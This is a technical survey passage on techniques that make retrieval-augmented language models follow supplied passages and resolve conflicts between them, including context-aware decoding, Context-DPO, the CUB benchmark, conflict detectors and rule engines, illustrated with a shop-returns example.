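The labels for the disputed questions came from two older models, Claude Instant and GPT-4, rather than from people. Each model judged which side a web page took, and the dataset kept only the pages on which they agreed. Pages with a mixed or unclear position were more likely to be excluded, so judges will probably find ordinary search results harder to label than the benchmark's pages.

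## Methods for making answers follow the passages

If an assistant ignores the supplied passages, its developer can change how the model picks each token, train it further, check the passages for conflicts before the model answers, or have a separate program apply the rules. Several of these methods make models follow a passage more closely. That helps if the passage is true and relevant, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when two passages disagree.

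### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the passages c and the question x, and once with the question alone. Each run gives every possible token y a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding draws the next token from

softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

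where both runs also see the answer written so far. This amounts to giving each token the weight p(y | c, x) · [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α, so tokens that the passages make more likely gain. At α = 0 the method changes nothing.

Suppose the shop starts accepting opened earphones and updates its page. A model that has learned that most shops refuse them might give "yes" a probability of 20% without the page and 45% with it. At α = 1, the weight of "yes" is 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01 and that of "no" is 0.55² / 0.80 = 0.38. Dividing each weight by their sum raises the probability of "yes" to 73%.

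On passages with a substituted answer, the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed passages well, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. These models date from 2023 or earlier and answered without reasoning.

#### Irrelevant and false passages

The formula has no term for whether a passage is true or even relevant. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, April 2026) tested the method and two later variants on Llama 3.1 and Ministral models, which gave short answers without reasoning first. Without a passage, the model correctly dated the normalisation of US relations with China to 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978, it answered 1978 under ordinary decoding, the original method and both variants.

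In another case, the passage named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, an answer the model already favored without the passage. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer, but context-aware decoding gave Richard Harris, the first actor. The subtraction probably explains the error. For example, if the passage lowered Gambon's probability from 99% to 90% and raised Harris's from 0.1% to 5%, Harris would get the larger weight at α = 1.

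Tao and Agrawal add a gate that chooses between the model's runs with and without the passage. When the two runs nearly agree and the run without the passage is confident, the gate uses that run. Otherwise it uses the run with the passage, unless that run is unsure, in which case it uses a contrastive formula. The formula was needed for 1% to 2% of tokens. Adding the gate to the three decoders raised accuracy by 7 to 42 percentage points on specially selected questions, but much of this gain seems to come from undoing damage that the decoders had caused. On 100 questions with distracting passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it under ordinary decoding, and 31% with the gate. Only Tao and Agrawal have reported tests of the gate, and they set its thresholds on the same selected questions.

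Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, point out that these decoders overwrite correct learned knowledge when the passage is wrong. Their method adjusts how much the passage influences each token. In their tests, it improved factual accuracy in such cases, though not faithfulness, raising the exact-match score from below 6 to between 16 and 33 out of 100.

#### Two passages that disagree

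Context-aware decoding can't distinguish between P1 and P4, because its formula treats all the passages as one block. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability for the kettle question when it has the two passages, but gives "yes" a probability of 70% without them. At α = 1, the formula then gives "no" a probability of 70%. The method favours the passage that contradicts the model's original guess, whether or not that passage is more reliable.

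Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a decoder for conflicts between passages. It uses two kinds of confidence, based on whether each document seems sufficient to answer the question and how confidently the model predicts the next token from it. The decoder had the best average score in their own tests. It should help when one document is irrelevant, but P1 and P4 both answer the kettle question clearly, so neither kind of confidence gives a reason to prefer one.

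### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation was the training stage that widened the FaithGap, but with different examples it can push a model towards its passages. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, altered facts in passages and wrote two replies to each question. The faithful reply y_w follows the altered passage and the "stubborn" reply y_l follows the real facts. In one example, the passages make the footballer Bobby Moore an American and name Željko Komšić as the US president. Asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the faithful reply is Komšić and the stubborn one is Charles III. For an input x, training reduces the loss

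−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the faithful reply gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the altered passage on questions about a single fact. The prompt used is the better of the two prompts that Bi and colleagues tried.

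| Model | Original | Special prompt | Trained on faithful replies only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Training on only the good replies had almost no effect, so the contrast with the stubborn replies seems to matter. The training replies give their reasoning steps before the answer, and the trained models probably did the same in the tests. On another set of altered passages, the special prompt alone raised Qwen2 from 54.8% to 87.0%, and Context-DPO raised it to 92.5%, so training isn't always much better than a good prompt.

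These are the developers' own figures for models from 2024 or earlier. Bi and colleagues also report that the trained models did about as well on *TruthfulQA* as before training. That test supplied no passages, so it can't show whether the models had become more likely to accept false ones, which is a concern because every training pair rewards a reply that repeats a falsehood. The training examples also aren't built around passages that contradict each other. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested the method in ordinary retrieval systems.

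### The CUB benchmark

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven techniques on up to nine models. It includes COIECD and ACD, two relatives of context-aware decoding, but not the original context-aware decoding or Context-DPO. Other researchers developed most of the techniques, so the comparison is largely independent. ACD is an exception, because one of CUB's two lead authors also led the work on it.

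The benchmark uses three datasets. CounterFact has one-sentence facts, many of them altered to contradict what models have learned. NQ has Wikipedia passages, some with substituted answers. DRUID, described in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), uses naturally occurring text. It pairs claims from fact-checking sites with evidence retrieved from the web, and people labeled 5,490 pairs by relevance and stance. For each pair, the model has to answer whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

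For a relevant passage, a model scores a point if it gives the answer that the passage supports. For an irrelevant one, it scores a point if it keeps the answer it gave without any passage. The "conflicting" passages in this benchmark contradict the model's learned answer or the correct one, not each other, so the results don't directly apply to the kettle example.

The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a 2024 model. On all three datasets, the score depends on the first token of the answer, so the model cannot write out any reasoning first.

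| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | NQ, conflicting | DRUID, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 31.0 |
| Choosing the best of 12 prompts | 98.6 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 48.1 |
| PH3, suppressing memory | 84.0 | 64.4 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
| PH3, suppressing context | 27.6 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 60.1 | 56.5 | 40.8 |
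| ACD | 11.5 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| Multi-agent | 11.6 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 73.3 |

(PH3 switches off parts of the network that favour either learned knowledge or the passage. In the multi-agent method, the model judges whether the passage is relevant, checks its own answer and may rewrite it.)

Three techniques help a great deal on the artificial CounterFact sentences but little or not at all on NQ and DRUID. This may be partly because the default prompt for CounterFact contained no instructions, while the defaults for NQ and DRUID did. Some of the apparent improvement in faithfulness on CounterFact may therefore only make up for the missing instructions.

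The techniques barely changed the scores on NQ and DRUID when averaged over models and types of passage, because gains on one type of passage came with losses on another. The multi-agent method more than doubled the score on irrelevant NQ passages, but it lowered the score on conflicting passages and reduced it from 76.2 to 66.1 on passages with the correct answer. When the model judged whether CounterFact sentences were relevant, it often called false sentences irrelevant because they were false.

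PH3's high DRUID score is misleading. With context suppressed, the model's score fell from 87.8 to 3.1 on evidence that agreed with the correct verdict, so it was probably answering "insufficient" to nearly everything. DRUID is also a weak test of how models handle irrelevant passages, because only 17 of its 4,302 test items have one. Some NQ passages labelled irrelevant may be relevant, since for 244 of them at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage.

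On the altered CounterFact sentences, the best prompt raised the share of answers that followed the sentences from 25.9% to 98.6% and lowered the share that agreed with the real facts from 42.0% to 1.9%. That prompt suits an operator who trusts the passages, but if some of them may be forged or out of date, it will make the assistant repeat those too.

### Detecting conflicts before answering

Other systems look for a conflict first and then choose how to answer. Versions of this approach include prompts that name the type of conflict, feedback from ConflictScore, and debates between agents. The systems below are more complex, and all their results come from their developers' own tests.

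#### Conflict signals in the prompt

In *Seeing through the Conflict* (January 2026), Ye, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that gives the model three numbers along with the text. The first measures how closely the question and passage match in subject, the second how factually consistent they are, and the third how well the model could answer without the passage. A small network turns these numbers into extra input that the model learns to use during training.

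With Llama 3 8B, the method detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for a prompt and 79.1 for the best rival. Adding 30% distracting passages lowered its score for correct answers by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 for the prompt. The researchers built the detection test themselves by generating paraphrases and contradictions of Wikidata facts. It is also unclear what factual consistency with a question means, since "Can I return the kettle on day 20?" makes no claim that a passage could contradict. The method mainly addresses conflicts between a passage and learned knowledge.

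Ye and colleagues also work out what a missed conflict costs. If the special handling brings the error rate back to its normal level ε whenever the detector raises an alarm, their formula reduces to

extra errors = ρα(ζ − ε)

where ρ is the share of questions with bad passages, α the share of those that the detector misses, and ζ the error rate on the missed ones. So a detector that misses half of the bad cases removes only half of the extra errors, however well the system handles the rest.

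#### ConflictRAG

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved passages in pairs. A small classifier handles the easy pairs and passes uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the cost by 62% but lowered accuracy to 90.8%, from 95.1% when the language model judged every pair. The system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. For factual conflicts, it ranks the sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. For temporal conflicts, it gives priority to the newest source, and for differences of opinion, it reports all sides.

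With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the method got 65.8% to 71.4% correct on three question sets, compared with 46.8% to 53.4% for a standard system. The best alternative, a chain-of-thought prompt for finding and resolving conflicts in one step, scored 5.3 to 6.1 points lower than the method. Part of this gap arose because the judge model tended to score well-labelled answers higher. Correcting for this reduced the gap to 3.1 to 3.7 points.

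None of the three types covers an exception. If the system labelled P1 and P2 a factual conflict, it would rank them and might discard the exception or the general rule. The types also fit the kettle case poorly, because the system would rank P1 above P4 or P4 above P1, even though nothing in the passages justifies either ranking.

#### Turning conflict into uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, avoid that forced choice. A small model scores how strongly each passage supports each possible answer, and leaves some weight unassigned to represent ignorance. Suppose P1 gives 0.8 to "yes" on the kettle and leaves 0.2 unassigned, and P4 gives 0.8 to "no" and leaves 0.2. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such scores, discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, which gives 0.44 to each answer and only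 0.11 to ignorance. At its most cautious setting, the new method moves the conflict into ignorance instead:

ignorance = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.68

Each answer keeps 0.16. Depending on how high the uncertainty is, the system answers directly, explains that the sources disagree, or abstains.

This method suits the kettle question well. On ambiguous questions from CRAG, a public test of retrieval systems, Hossain and colleagues report that the rate of properly resolved conflicts rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, and estimate that hallucinations fell from 45.3% to 34.8%. They used Llama 3 models from 2024, which were not trained to reason before answering. Like ConflictScore, the method would probably treat an exception as a conflict, so it might report a disagreement about opened, working earphones.

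#### Training on written reasoning

Mishra and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to write out their reasoning in a fixed order. The model first judges each passage, then names one of the five conflict types from CONFLICTS, and finally answers or refuses.

The clearest result is for refusals when the passages are insufficient. The F1 for correct refusals was at most 0.429 for the original models and at least 0.826 after training, even with a 40-word prompt. Training on the answers alone was less effective. However, the refusal examples in the training data and in the test come from the same earlier dataset, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that dataset's style.

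When a question had a correct answer, training did not consistently make the models better at stating it. Their scores rose in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Telling the trained models the true conflict type improved how well their answers fit the conflict by only 1.3 points on average, although judge models agreed poorly with people on that measure. The trained models' replies were also about ten times longer than those of models trained only on answers, which raises the cost when usage is billed by the token.

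### Rule engines

A language model can also read the text while a separate program applies the rules. In the shop example, the model would extract from a customer's message that the item is a pair of earphones, opened, faulty and 10 days old. A rule engine would then apply P1, P2 and P3 in their order of priority and return "yes". Once it has the facts and rules, the engine can work through a chain of exceptions without skipping any or mixing up their order.

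In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) tested such a system, built on their own engine, on a portfolio of 100 agreements. A model alone answered single decisions and four-step chains correctly, but at a low effort setting it failed all six questions that required a complete list. When the model extracted the facts and the rules compiled the lists, the system answered all 10 questions correctly. A shop that handles one customer at a time might gain little, since the model alone already answered single decisions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction would pay for itself only after about 36 questions.

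#### Errors in the extracted facts

Most remaining errors occur in translating between prose and rules. To limit them, Handschuh and colleagues require the model to provide a quotation for each extracted fact, and the program checks that the quotation appears in the document. This catches invented text but not misreadings of real text. The check can also reject correct values, as it did with an open model of 8 billion parameters, where accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

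If a customer doesn't mention opening the earphones, an engine that makes the closed-world assumption will treat them as unopened. An engine without that assumption can leave the fact unknown and have the assistant ask the customer.

Another translation step turns the engine's decision back into prose. One safeguard checks that the reply contains the decision word, such as "admitted", but a reply containing "not admitted" would also pass, even though it means the opposite.

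#### Errors in the extracted rules

Someone also has to turn the policy into rules. In five runs, Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft a rule from the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." The final rule passed six hidden test cases in all five runs, though two runs needed a repair first. When the checker's error message included the fix, the model repaired 14 of 15 faulty drafts within two attempts, compared with 8 of 15 otherwise.

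That sentence has no exceptions, and a rule can pass every test and still be wrong in an untested case. For example, P3 lets customers return faulty items "whether or not they have opened them". A model might encode this as "if the item is faulty, allow the return", without the time limit in P1. The rule would be right for all three of the shop's customers, but it would also accept faulty earphones after 200 days, which the shop probably didn't intend. An engine would apply that mistake to every customer. Simpson and colleagues tested their engine on rules they had encoded themselves, so their test didn't cover this step.

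Whoever writes the rules also has to rank them by priority. For P1 and P4, they would have to ask the shop which return period applies.
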